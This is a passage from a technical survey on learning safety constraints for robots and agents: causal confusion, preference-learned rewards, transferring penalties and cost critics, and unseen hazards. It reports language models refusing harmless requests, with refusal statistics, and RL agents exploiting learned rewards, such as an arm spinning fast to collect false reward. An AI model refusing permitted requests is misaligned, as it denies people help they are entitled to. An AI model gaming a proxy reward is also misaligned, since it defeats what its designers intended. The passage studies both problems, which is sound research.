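| Task | Collisions, inferred labels | Success, inferred labels | Collisions, true labels | Success, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that can stop at once | 0% | 80.6% | 0% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.6% | 99.4% |
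| Dubins car | 1.8% | 97.6% | 0.3% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1% | 77.2% | 1.5% | 98.0% |

The inferred labels worked almost as well as the true ones for the pendulum and the car, but much less well for the quadrotor. Part of that gap came from a shortcut that speeds up training by trying a coarse grid of actions. Without the shortcut, the quadrotor's collision rate fell to 9.3% and its success rate rose to 87.6%. ROCBF, an earlier method that treats the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe, also had no collisions with the first robot, but it reached the goal in only 9.8% of runs.

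Poor coverage still created spurious hazards. The first robot's demonstrations were concentrated around the obstacle, so the constraint marked the open space further away as unsafe. Spurious hazards also arise when the expert has a preference that the reference controller lacks. Performance was also highly sensitive to the threshold that separates safe from unsafe, which ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 across the tasks. The suggested method for choosing it is to try several values on validation data, which a designer moving to a new task may not have.

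All four tests used the same dynamics for learning and for use. If the dynamics differ, the filter can intervene too late. In the car with weak brakes, a filter using the formula for the strong brakes would first intervene at 16.25 metres, and even with full braking from there, the car would hit the tree at 5.9 metres per second.

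## Incidental features mistaken for hazards

A constraint can fail even on the machine that learned it if the agent recognises hazards by the wrong feature. In causal confusion, a learner relies on a feature that accompanied the true cause of harm in training but does not itself cause harm. The red mat in the old kitchen was such a feature, since the hazard was the hot kettle that stood on it.

Suppose a delivery robot learns from people walking through an office building where cleaners put yellow tape on every tile with a spill. People walk around these tiles even when the detour takes longer, so the robot correctly infers that the tiles are forbidden. But "avoid tape" and "avoid spills" forbid the same tiles in this building, so both rules fit the demonstrations equally well. A neural network could learn either, and yellow tape is easier to detect in a camera image than clear water.

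The company then moves the robot to another building. Painters have left tape on five dry tiles, and three other tiles are wet but have no tape. The tape rule gives five false alarms and three misses:

| Rule | Spurious hazards (false alarms) | Missed dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid tape | 5 | 3 |
| Avoid spills | 0 | 0 |
| Avoid any tile with tape or a spill | 5 | 0 |
| Avoid only tiles with both tape and a spill | 0 | 3 |

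All four rules worked perfectly in the first building. Joining the features with "or" removes the misses but keeps the false alarms, while joining them with "and" removes the false alarms but keeps the misses. A cautious designer might prefer "or", because it misses nothing as long as the real cause is on the list. But a longer list makes the rule more restrictive. If ten incidental features accompanied the spills, and each now appears independently on 5% of the safe tiles, the rule forbids about 40% of the safe floor.

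The robot can choose between the rules by combining two other observations, but not by seeing more walks round taped spills. If someone makes a long detour round an untaped spill, the robot can discard "avoid tape" and "avoid tiles with both tape and a spill". If someone steps on a taped dry tile, it can discard "avoid tape" and "avoid tiles with either tape or a spill". Together, the two observations leave only "avoid spills".

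An agent can also learn a false sign of safety. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that trains in sunny California and associates a blue sky with safety. On a clear winter morning, that car could miss the ice on the road.

### Causal confusion in imitation

The best-known experiments involve behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to predict an expert's actions from what the expert could see. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the problem with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. If each braking lasts 20 video frames and the light comes on after the first, this rule is right for 19 of them. But when the network drives, the light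 stays off until the car brakes, so the car never starts braking for a pedestrian. A network that can't see the dashboard drives better because it has to respond to the pedestrian instead.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the real hazard in this example as a hidden common cause. The pedestrian makes the driver brake, which turns on the light. Similarly, a spill makes people slip and leads a cleaner to put down tape, but removing the tape doesn't dry the floor.

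de Haan and colleagues tested the effect on two control tasks and three Atari games. In one version of each task, they added the expert's previous action to the input, as an extra number or a symbol on the screen. Experts often repeat their last action, so it predicts the next one well. All the networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings they had not trained on. Without the previous action, they approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew. With it, they needed many more demonstrations or never got there. In the game Pong, the network with the extra symbol made better predictions but played worse.

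They also cite an earlier driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which compared networks with and without a history of the car's positions. The network with the history predicted the recorded driving better, but it drove only about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. Collision counts varied a lot between runs. Causal confusion from the added history is a plausible explanation, but the experiment did not isolate it.

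### Finding the true causes by intervention

The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose is to train policies that use different features and then find out which one works. With n features there are 2ⁿ possible subsets, so they train a single network that can act on any of them. At each training step, the algorithm hides a random subset of the features and tells the network which ones it has hidden. It then looks for the best subset in one of two ways:

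- **Running the policies.** The agent picks a subset, acts on it for a whole episode and records the total reward. A linear regression estimates how much each feature helps or hurts, and the agent uses the estimates to pick the next subset.
- **Asking the expert.** The agent collects situations in which the policies disagree most, asks the expert what to do there, and favours the subsets whose policies agree with the answers.

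In the two control tasks, running the policies identified the correct features and, after tens of episodes, brought the reward close to that of networks without the misleading input. It also improved play in all three Atari games. Asking the expert helped in the control tasks and took far fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method that keeps asking the expert about situations the learner reaches. It did not help in the Atari games, where de Haan and colleagues think agreement with the expert was a poor guide to the actual reward.

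The method needs each feature as a separate input. When the researchers mixed the three inputs of one control task, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with policy runs and from −140 to −165 with expert answers. For the Atari games, they first trained another network to split each image into 30 or 50 features. A robot would need something similar to separate the tape from the water beneath it in its camera images.

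Running a policy on the same road is enough to expose the brake-light mistake, because the light depends on the car's own actions. This remedy doesn't work for tape, because the robot's actions don't affect where the cleaners put it. In the first building, a policy that avoids tape and one that avoids spills earn the same reward however often the robot runs them. To tell them apart, someone has to remove the tape from a spill, in which case the robot may slip, or put tape on a dry tile.

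Later work looks for easier ways to get the same information. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, vary the system's starting state to find features that don't influence the expert, without querying the expert or using rewards. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides a feature that does influence the expert. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people look to guide the network's attention. This should help with a brake light, since drivers watch the road, but it may help less with the tape, since people avoiding a spill probably look at the tape too. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes existing solutions as heuristic or specific to one environment.

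Agents that learn from their own experience can have the same fault. Suau (2025) explains in *Breaking Habits* that an agent's policy affects what it observes, so its habits can create correlations between observations and rewards that disappear once it leaves its usual routes. A constraint learned from an agent's own violations could also reflect such correlations.

### Rewards learned from preferences

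In preference learning, the learner sees pairs of runs, A and B, with a label for the better one. It fits a reward r so that the probability of preferring B is

exp(r(B)) / [ exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) ],

where r(A) and r(B) are the total rewards of the two runs. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward networks this way on 52,326 pairs. The labels came from a known true reward, and the runs ranged from expert to completely random behaviour. The researchers then trained one agent on the learned reward and another on the true one:

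| Task for a simulated robot arm | Unseen pairs ranked correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The agents had optimised the learned rewards successfully. In the reaching task, the failing agent scored 45.0 on the learned reward, while the agent trained on the true reward scored only 3.4. The failing agent folded up its arm and spun it very fast. Faster rotation was correlated with slightly higher reward in the training runs, so the network learned a small positive weight for it. This weight did little harm when the network ranked ordinary runs, but an agent could collect a lot of false reward by spinning the arm much faster than any in the data.

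In the reaching task, the true reward depends only on the distance between fingertip and target and on motor effort. The other eight inputs, which include joint angles and rotation speeds, are distractors. Performance improved drastically when Tien and colleagues removed all eight, and it fell almost linearly with the number they left in. They also used a symmetric form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the optimised agent strayed from the training runs. In the scratching task, this divergence was 18.7 with distractors and 8.6 without.

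Removing distractors did not help in the feeding task, where the divergence rose from 4.7 to 7.0. The main error there involved a relevant feature, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. Nearly all the training runs approached from in front of the face, and the network learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. The robot therefore pushed the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. A learned constraint could fail in the same way. If a robot only sees people approach a hot stove from the left and stop short, it may learn that every position further right is forbidden, including the safe floor on the other side.

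A larger data set did not reliably fix the problem either. Going from 780 pairs to 52,326 raised success from 5.7% to 60.3% in feeding, but only from 4.0% to 10.0% in reaching and from 0% to 1.3% in scratching. Whether the network's input includes the true cause can matter more. In a separate feeding test, success was 97.3% when the reward network's input included the food and 4.0% when it did not. An agent trained on the true reward fed the person in 99% of runs without observing the food, so the missing input had harmed the learned reward, not the agent's ability to act. By analogy, a robot whose camera can't detect water has little to learn from except tape.

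In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) planted false cues in small grid worlds. In one, an agent carrying a glass of water has to cross a row of lava through a gap. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops, so calm water goes with success in runs that end at the goal, although the agent could calm it by stopping anywhere. With standard preference learning, the average return over five training runs was 8.7, with a standard deviation of 12.8. Chen and colleagues attribute most of the variation to how often the learned reward adopted the false cue. Their method, which chooses more informative comparisons and builds a full ranking, averaged 17.7 with a standard deviation of 2.0, but they call the statistical evidence for its advantage across the tasks "not particularly strong".

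### False associations from pooled demonstrations

A false association can arise from the way a designer combines the data, even if no single source contains it. Suppose a robot learns from recordings made in two buildings with 100 tiles each. The first has leaking pipes and a mostly blue floor, while the second is drier and mostly grey. People avoid every wet tile and cross every dry one, and within each building blue tiles are no more likely to be wet than grey ones:

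| | Blue tiles avoided | Grey tiles avoided |
|---|---|---|
| First building | 40 of 80 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Second building | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Both together | 42 of 100 (42%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

In the pooled data, people avoid blue tiles more than twice as often as grey ones. A robot that can't see water reliably would learn to treat blue as a warning.

*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) describes a related problem, in which the demonstrations come from experts with different preferences. Pooling the demonstrations labels every step "expert". If most of the recordings come from one person who likes the window route, passing the window then looks like part of the task.

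Their remedy keeps the sources apart and looks for a reward that fits each of them in the same way. For each source e, let Lₑ be the error of the learned reward φ on that source's demonstrations. The method minimises

Σₑ [ Lₑ(φ) + κ ‖∇_w Lₑ(w φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1,

where w is a scale factor on the reward and κ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient shows how much a source would gain if it could rescale the reward for itself. The penalty is zero only if no source would gain from this. In the tile example, a rule based on colour predicts that people avoid 42% of blue tiles, which is too low for the first building and too high for the second. A rule based on water needs no adjustment in either.

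Ovinnikov and colleagues first tried this on a grid with three groups of experts, who took different routes to the same goal and supplied very unequal numbers of runs. The standard method learned a reward that overfitted the demonstrated routes. With the penalty, the learned reward accounted for the different routes and depended less on which group had supplied the runs.

They then learned rewards for five simulated robots, changed the robots' body masses at random, and trained new agents on the learned rewards. The table shows the true reward these agents earned when the researchers used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method, with no penalty, with a penalty for abrupt changes in its output, and with the invariance penalty:

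| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

The invariance penalty did best on four of the five robots, but the smoothness penalty worked about as well for the hopper and the half-cheetah, so much of the gain on those two may come from restraining the network in general rather than from removing false associations. The demonstrations came from trained policies with random noise added to their actions, and they differed much less than demonstrations from two people or two buildings would. The researchers tuned the penalty's strength separately for each robot, and they name its dependence on the data and environment as the method's main limitation.

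The penalty can't solve the original tape problem. If the cleaners in every source building tape off every spill, tape predicts avoidance as consistently as water does. The penalty could also discourage the use of water, a real danger sign, if people in one building wear rubber boots and walk through the spills.

### Refusals triggered by wording

Language models make a similar mistake when they refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed the harmful part of requests in a safety-training set, so that a request for instructions on breaking into a filing cabinet became one for help with opening it legally. A Llama 3 model refused 3.6% of these harmless versions before safety training and all of them after training on refusals alone. When ordinary harmless requests carried 80% of the weight in training, it still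 refused 71%. Using harmless requests modelled on the harmful ones instead cut refusals on a difficult set of harmless prompts from 99.9% to 59.2%, but the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse on one benchmark rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested eight models on harmless prompts that the models tended to refuse. Replacing one word with a synonym lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points. Jordan (2026), however, in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave 7,664 prompts to six recent commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026, and found that they answered nearly all the prompts in the best-known harmless collections.

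### Evidence about constraints themselves

Most of the evidence on causal confusion bears only indirectly on safety constraints. De Haan and colleagues studied agents that copied actions, while Tien and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Ovinnikov and colleagues studied agents that learned rewards. None of the four studies trained a separate constraint, so none measured how many spurious hazards or missed dangers one would contain.

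There is still good reason to expect the same fault in learned constraints. Hugessen and colleagues showed that inferring a constraint is closely related to inferring a reward. A cost network is also no better equipped than a reward network to distinguish tape from water. The consequences would differ, though, because an agent seeks out a feature that a reward wrongly favours, as the spinning arm did, but avoids one that a constraint wrongly forbids. Optimisation instead makes missed dangers worse, since an agent seeking reward will walk through an untaped spill if that is the shortest route.

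One driving experiment suggests that learning a constraint can reduce the confusion of incidental features with hazards. In *Learning Soft Driving Constraints from Vectorized Scene Embeddings while Imitating Expert Trajectories* (2024), a planner trained without a constraint module attended to irrelevant parts of the scene and had collisions. With the module, it attended more to relevant road users. The experiment compared the module with only one baseline and did not test whether the constraint relied on incidental features.

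Lindner and colleagues come closer to the tape problem in their simulated driving test. They limited the possible constraints to four features that represented undesired events, and left out features such as speed and heading, which reflected the drivers' preferences. They note that their method also works with all the features, but then needs more numerous and diverse demonstrations to learn that the other features are safe.

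Transfer tests often preserve the link between a hazard and its incidental features. In *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024), a robot learned to avoid four cups and still avoided them when the researchers changed its starting points and goals. The cups stayed in the same positions, so a network that had only memorised those positions could also have passed.

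## Reusing penalties and cost critics in a new task

Suppose the delivery robot has correctly learned that spills are the hazard and that tape is harmless. It can still go wrong in the next building, because it also needs to know how much risk is acceptable there and which actions lead to a fall. A designer can carry over four quantities from the source task, and each depends on different things:

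| Quantity | What it expresses | What can make it wrong in the target task |
|---|---|---|
| Cost function c | How harmful each state and action is | Different hazards, or errors made in the source task |
| Cost limit d | How much total cost is acceptable | Longer runs, a different discount factor, more serious harm |
| Multiplier λ | How much reward justifies one unit of cost | Any change in rewards, dynamics, costs or the limit |
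| Cost critic | How much cost will follow an action | Different hazards or dynamics, or different behaviour after the action |

The limit is a single number, so it is easy to copy without checking that it suits the new task. If shifts in the new building are five times as long, a limit of 0.1 falls per shift allows only a fifth as many falls per hour. If falls there are down a flight of stairs instead of onto carpet, a limit of 0.1 may be far too high.

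### A multiplier that no longer fits

In the source task, crossing a spill incurs 1 unit of cost and saves the robot time worth 5 units of reward. The cost limit is zero. Training arrives at a multiplier of 6, so a crossing scores 5 − 6 = −1 and the robot walks round the spill. Any multiplier above 5 would have had the same effect, so the value 6 is very weak evidence of how bad a slip is.

The new building has rubber floors, and its managers tolerate one crossing per shift. The cost function is still correct, and the designer copies the multiplier along with it:

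| Shift | Short cuts across spills | What the limit allows | What a penalty of 6 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | One, worth 4 | Taking it | Blocks it, since 4 − 6 = −2 |
| Busy | Three, worth 20 each | Taking one of them | Lets through all three, since 20 − 6 = 14 |

The robot is over-conservative on the quiet shift and exceeds the limit by two crossings on the busy one. A different fixed penalty would not solve both problems. The quiet shift needs a multiplier of 4 or less, but on the busy shift the robot takes all three short cuts if the multiplier is below 20 and none if it is above. At exactly 20 it has no preference, and only the limit can make it stop after one.

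Constrained algorithms therefore adjust λ as they train, but the robot breaks the limit in the meantime. Suppose every shift is busy and λ rises by 0.5 after each shift that exceeds the limit. Starting from 6, λ takes 28 shifts to reach 20, and the robot makes 56 forbidden crossings along the way. Starting from zero, it would take 40 shifts and 80 crossings. The old multiplier is far too low for busy shifts, but it is still a better starting point than zero. On quiet shifts, zero would have been correct from the start.

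### Penalties compared with constraints

A penalty can fail in a new task even if the reward for the dangerous option does not rise. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the shortest path to a goal has a reward of 10 but goes through an unsafe state. The second shortest avoids that state and has a reward of 9, and the expert always takes it. A learner can explain this choice by forbidding the unsafe state or by giving it a penalty slightly greater than 1.

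A penalty of 1.5 lowers the value of the unsafe path from 10 to 8.5. In the target task, the unsafe path still earns 10 before the penalty, but the safe path now earns only 8. The agent with the penalty goes through the unsafe state because 8.5 is more than 8. The agent with the constraint takes the safe path, as it would for any rewards. The penalty was just large enough to explain the expert's choice in the source task, and that size depended on how much the safe path earned there.

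Liu and colleagues note that learning a penalty first and converting it into a constraint later requires the optimal multiplier, and that finding this multiplier amounts to solving the original constrained problem. They leave open whether this approach would save any work.

Yue and colleagues study the same choice in more depth, comparing the learned penalty, which they call a reward correction, with a separately learned cost function. The correction is easier to learn. Their upper bound on the number of samples it needs is lower by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², or about 11 at the discount factor γ = 0.7 they use in their grid experiments.

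A correction that is large enough in the source task can be too small after transfer. In one example, an agent on a grid of two columns and five rows has to reach a goal worth 10, and a forbidden cell lies on the direct route. The source task uses a correction of −3 on that cell. At the cell just before it, going straight on scores 1.9 and turning aside scores 2.4, so the agent turns aside. In the target task, the goal is worth 20 and the agent sometimes moves at random in four of the cells. Going straight on now scores 6.8 and turning aside scores 4.0, so the agent enters the forbidden cell.

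Yue and colleagues also measured how large a change it takes. On one of their four grids, with a small positive cost limit, they raised the reward at the goal in steps from its source value of 1:

| Reward at the goal in the target task | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward correction | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Learned cost function | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |

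A 40% increase caused no harm but a 60% increase did, so a designer who tried only small changes would have missed the problem. In the transfer tests, where the target rewards were 2 to 15 times the source reward, the corrections led to violations on all four grids, while the learned costs led to none.

The half-cheetah gave a similar result. Its target task raised the reward by just 10% and added noise to the robot's observations. The reward correction had eliminated violations sooner than the cost function in the source task, but it failed to prevent them in the target task, where the cost function did better. The test used only three random seeds, and because it changed the reward and the noise together, it doesn't show which was responsible.

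When the limit is positive, new dynamics can make a learned cost unsafe even if the hazard is the same. Yue and colleagues constructed a case in which entering a cell really costs 1, the learner's estimate is 0.85, and the limit is 0.8 (leaving out a discount that applies equally to all three). Both the true and the estimated cost exceed the limit, so the agent avoids the cell in the source task and the error has no effect. In the target task, the agent has a 10% chance of slipping sideways, so it enters the cell on only 90% of its attempts. The true expected cost is 0.9, still over the limit, but the estimate falls to 0.765 and the agent takes the path through the cell.

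In their analysis, the value of an action under a reward correction can shift because the rewards, the dynamics or the policy changed, but its expected cost can shift only through the dynamics and the policy. A change in rewards therefore doesn't directly affect expected cost, as long as the agent obeys a limit on the cost instead of subtracting it from the reward at a fixed rate. Lindner and colleagues also favour inferring constraints when the learner doesn't know the reward, and prove that inverse reinforcement learning cannot guarantee safety in that setting.

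### What a cost critic predicts

A cost function gives the cost of a single step. To avoid a fall, the robot also has to know which earlier actions lead to one, and a cost critic estimates this. Let I(s) be 1 if s is a failure state and 0 otherwise. Srinivasan and colleagues define the critic by the recursion

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) γ E[ Q(s′, a′) ],

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the policy π chooses there. In a failure state, Q is 1. Anywhere else, it is the average value of Q one step later, reduced by the safety discount γ. With γ = 1, Q is the probability that the agent will ever fail. The agent rejects an action if Q exceeds a threshold ε.

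Tasks can't necessarily share a critic, even though no reward appears in the recursion, because s′ depends on the dynamics and a′ depends on the policy. Q(s, a) is the chance of failure if the agent takes action a and then follows π, the policy the critic was trained on.

Suppose a corridor runs beside an open stairwell for ten steps, and the source policy had a 10% chance of falling at each step. Ignoring the discount, its chance of falling somewhere along the corridor was 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. A critic trained on its behaviour gives the corridor a risk of 0.65, so with a threshold of 0.1 the robot never enters. If the target policy has a 0.1% chance of falling per step, its true risk is about 1%. The corridor has become a spurious hazard, although the stairs, the robot and the definition of failure are the same.

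A careful source policy can cause the opposite error, because its critic estimates risk as if careful steps will follow whatever the robot does now. An action with a 5% chance of a fall has an estimated total risk of about 6%, which is under the threshold. A robot that takes such an action at each of the ten steps passes every check but has a 40% chance of falling.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that filtering actions keeps the chance of failure below the threshold, but they exclude this case by assuming that any action that can lead directly to failure does so with a probability above the threshold. They also assume that the critic is accurate, that the source data cover every state and action the agent meets in the target task, and that a safe action is always available. They did not impose these assumptions in their experiments.

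A designer can instead keep the recorded steps and fit a new critic to them, drawing a′ in the recursion from the new policy. The records can be reused because each one lists the state, the action, the next state and whether a failure occurred, none of which depends on what the robot did afterwards. Refitting works if the dynamics have not changed and the records include the careful steps that the new policy will take.

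### Early experiments with safety critics

Three studies from 2020 developed cost critics to make learning safer. A critic trained on everything an agent ever did would be too pessimistic, because early random behaviour makes even cautious actions look risky. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore trained theirs mostly on recent runs in which the critic had already filtered the actions. With this approach, the critic at first expected most actions to fail and rejected nearly all the safe ones. As a compromise, they let the filter choose the agent's actions but used the unfiltered policy to choose the next action, a′, in the critic's recursive update.

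The policy and critic were then transferred to harder or altered tasks. A four-legged robot that had learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second had to walk at 0.4, or with 25% more friction under its feet. A robot hand that had learned to turn a cube 90 degrees had to turn it 135 degrees. In a navigation task, the agent had to reach the goal by crossing a narrow bridge with lava on both sides, and random disturbances could push it off.

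The agent fell into the lava in only 1% of navigation runs. While learning to walk faster, the four-legged robot fell about 5% of the time, roughly a third as often as an agent without a critic. The hand dropped the cube less often than with any comparison method, but the agent without a critic ended up better at turning it. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the filtered policy as overly cautious on this task, where the critic reduced both cost and reward.

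In an ablation with the four-legged robot, they compared a critic that they kept training on new runs in the source task with one that they did not. The critic with continued training led to significantly more reward in the target task, which they attribute to less excessive pessimism.

The threshold and the safety discount also come from the source task, because tuning them in the target task would be unsafe. By default, Srinivasan and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1 and a discount of 0.7. With these values, the filter rejects an action that is certain to lead to failure in six steps, which scores 0.7⁶ = 0.12, but accepts one that is certain to lead to failure in seven, which scores 0.08. If a heavier robot needs ten steps to regain its balance, the filter could therefore let it pass the last point of recovery, even with a perfectly accurate critic.

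The second study replaces the filter with a separate policy for emergencies. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) train one policy only for the task and another only to reduce the critic's estimate of risk. If the task policy proposes an action that the critic rates too risky, the recovery policy acts instead. Both the critic and the recovery policy learn from recorded violations before the task begins.

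The Recovery RL paper scores each method by dividing successes by violations, after adding one to each. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in six simulated tasks, and three times higher on a physical surgical robot that had to move its tip to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching obstacles. The ratio can mislead, because a robot that never moves scores 1, the same as a robot with 100 successes and 100 violations. The paper also gives the separate counts for one task, lifting a block without toppling its neighbours, where the best version of Recovery RL had more successes and fewer violations than every other method.

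In the same task, performance dropped sharply without the early training on recorded violations. It dropped much less when the critic and recovery policy had this training but stopped learning afterwards. A thousand recorded steps were enough for good results. These findings are encouraging for the reuse of safety data, but they are not evidence about transfer between tasks. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the records could come from other tasks in the same environment, but they collected theirs with simple controllers they designed for the purpose, such as one that steered towards the nearest obstacle.

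In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) deliberately train the critic to overestimate risk. Their training objective raises the estimated risk of actions that the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the recorded data. An action that the policy favours but has rarely tried therefore gets a higher risk estimate than it would from the data alone. The agent draws up to 100 actions to find one below the risk threshold, and if none qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. Across five simulated tasks, the method reduced the rate of catastrophic failure by up to 50% compared with earlier methods for safe exploration. Deliberate overestimation makes sense when a failure is much worse than a delay, but it would add to any excess caution that a critic brings from a source task.

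### Why excess caution persists

An agent's experience in the target task corrects the critic's underestimates of risk much more readily than its overestimates. If the critic underestimates a risk, the agent takes the action, eventually fails, and has the data to raise the estimate. If the critic overestimates a risk, the agent avoids the action and collects no data about it.

Suppose the critic from the clumsy policy rates a harmless turn at 0.3, and the threshold is 0.1. If each safe visit lowered the estimate by 10%, 11 visits would bring it below the threshold. But the filter rejects the turn every time, so the robot never makes the first visit. It could work in the building for years with an excellent safety record and still gather no evidence that the turn is safe.

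The details of the three methods affect how hard the error is to correct. Srinivasan and colleagues' algorithm for the target task updates only the policy and the multipliers, so the critic would stay the same even if the robot made the turn. When no action passes the filter, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. They observed that this usually steadies the robot but limits the reward it can collect for the rest of the episode.

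Recovery RL keeps updating its critic, but with the action that the recovery policy took, so the effect of the rejected action stays unknown. The task policy, meanwhile, learns as if its own proposed action had produced the recovery's result. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task. But if the critic wrongly rejects a useful action, the task policy learns that proposing it does not advance the task, and may stop proposing it. Correcting the critic later would then not immediately bring the action back.

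Bharadhwaj and colleagues set the threshold to (1 − γ)(χ − F), where χ is the permitted failure rate and F is the failure rate in the previous round of training. An agent that fails less gets a looser threshold, which could in principle let it retry actions it had avoided. But the effect is small. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.1 and no failures, the threshold is 0.001, far below the critic's estimate of 0.3 for the turn.

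A neural network may still lower its risk estimate for the turn after safe visits to similar places. Developers can also collect the missing data where a fall does no damage. Srinivasan and colleagues do this in the source task, deliberately picking actions just under the threshold so that the critic learns where the boundary lies. If the critic is used as a penalty, with λQ subtracted from the reward, a large enough reward will make the agent try the turn, but it will also make the agent try turns that the critic correctly judged dangerous.

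### Estimating a new multiplier for each task

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, carry over several old policies and work out a new multiplier for each target task. They describe every step by a list of features φ, such as whether the robot made a delivery or crossed a spill. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, φ · w_r, and so is the cost, φ · w_c. For each old policy π, the agent learns the successor features

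ψ_π(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φₜ ],

which are the discounted totals of each feature that it can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows π from then on.

The expected reward of an old policy is then ψ_π · w_r, and its expected cost is ψ_π · w_c. If a new task changes only the weights, the agent can evaluate all its old policies without running any of them. In each state it chooses the action with the highest value of

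ψ_π(s, a) · w_r − λ ψ_π(s, a) · w_c

across all the old policies. (Feng and colleagues use a safety score that has to stay above a threshold. This is the same rule written with costs.)

Suppose the delivery robot has two old policies. The fast one makes three deliveries per shift and crosses two spills, and the careful one makes two deliveries and crosses none. In the target task a delivery is worth 20 and the limit is one crossing per shift on average. The scores depend on the multiplier:

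| Multiplier | Fast policy | Careful policy | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, from the source task | 60 − 12 = 48 | 40 | Fast, which exceeds the limit |
| 10 | 60 − 20 = 40 | 40 | Either |
| 15 | 60 − 30 = 30 | 40 | Careful, with no crossings |

The right multiplier is 10, which lets the robot alternate between the two policies. It can then average one crossing and 50 units of reward per shift, the highest average reward possible with these two policies within the limit. Feng and colleagues find the multiplier with an iterative algorithm, which they prove converges.

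They also bound how much worse the transferred policy can be than the best one for the target task, with reward and weighted cost combined. The bound grows with the difference between the tasks' rewards, the difference between their costs after multiplication by λ, and the error in the estimated multiplier. That last error is multiplied by 2/(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.95 an error of 1 in λ adds 40 to the bound. Errors in the predicted costs count more when λ is large. Because the bound combines reward and cost, a small bound does not guarantee that the agent stays within the cost limit.

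In a grid world and two simulated robot tasks, the method visited unsafe states less often than the alternatives, including a transfer method that ignored safety and another that avoided variable returns. Feng and colleagues report that transfer improved both reward and safety.

The approach still depends on the source task in two ways. Successor features predict what follows an action under the source task's dynamics, so they are as unreliable as an old cost critic when those dynamics change, for example on a slippery floor. The features must also include whatever is dangerous in the target task. If no feature responds to a gas leak, the leak's predicted cost is zero, and adjusting λ cannot correct it.

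## Dangers missing from the source task

A missing feature, as with the gas leak, is only one reason why a learned constraint can miss a danger. Suppose the delivery robot moves from offices to a warehouse:

| Why the danger is missing | Example in the warehouse | What the robot can detect |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard never appeared in the source task | The open edge of a loading dock | That the edge looks unfamiliar, if the robot checks for this |
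| The robot lacks the feature that reveals the hazard | Clear ice in a cold store, which looks like dry floor to its camera | Nothing |
| A simplified model hid the hazard | A tall load that tips over in fast turns, which the simulator treated as part of the robot | Nothing until the load starts to tip |

A robot that stops whenever something looks new would be safe at the dock but not on the ice. (An inactive constraint, such as the vans' speed limit in town, can also leave a danger unmarked.)

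### Why an unseen hazard can get a low cost

The cost function might be a weighted sum of features, one of which responds to dock edges. This feature was zero throughout the source task, so its weight had no effect on the training error. Training methods often penalise large weights, which would push this one to zero and lead the robot to treat the edge as harmless.

A neural network may do something similar. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) trained networks on eight sets of images or text. As the test inputs became less familiar, the networks' outputs tended to drift towards a constant, often close to the best answer a network could give without looking at its input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's fixed terms dominated the output.

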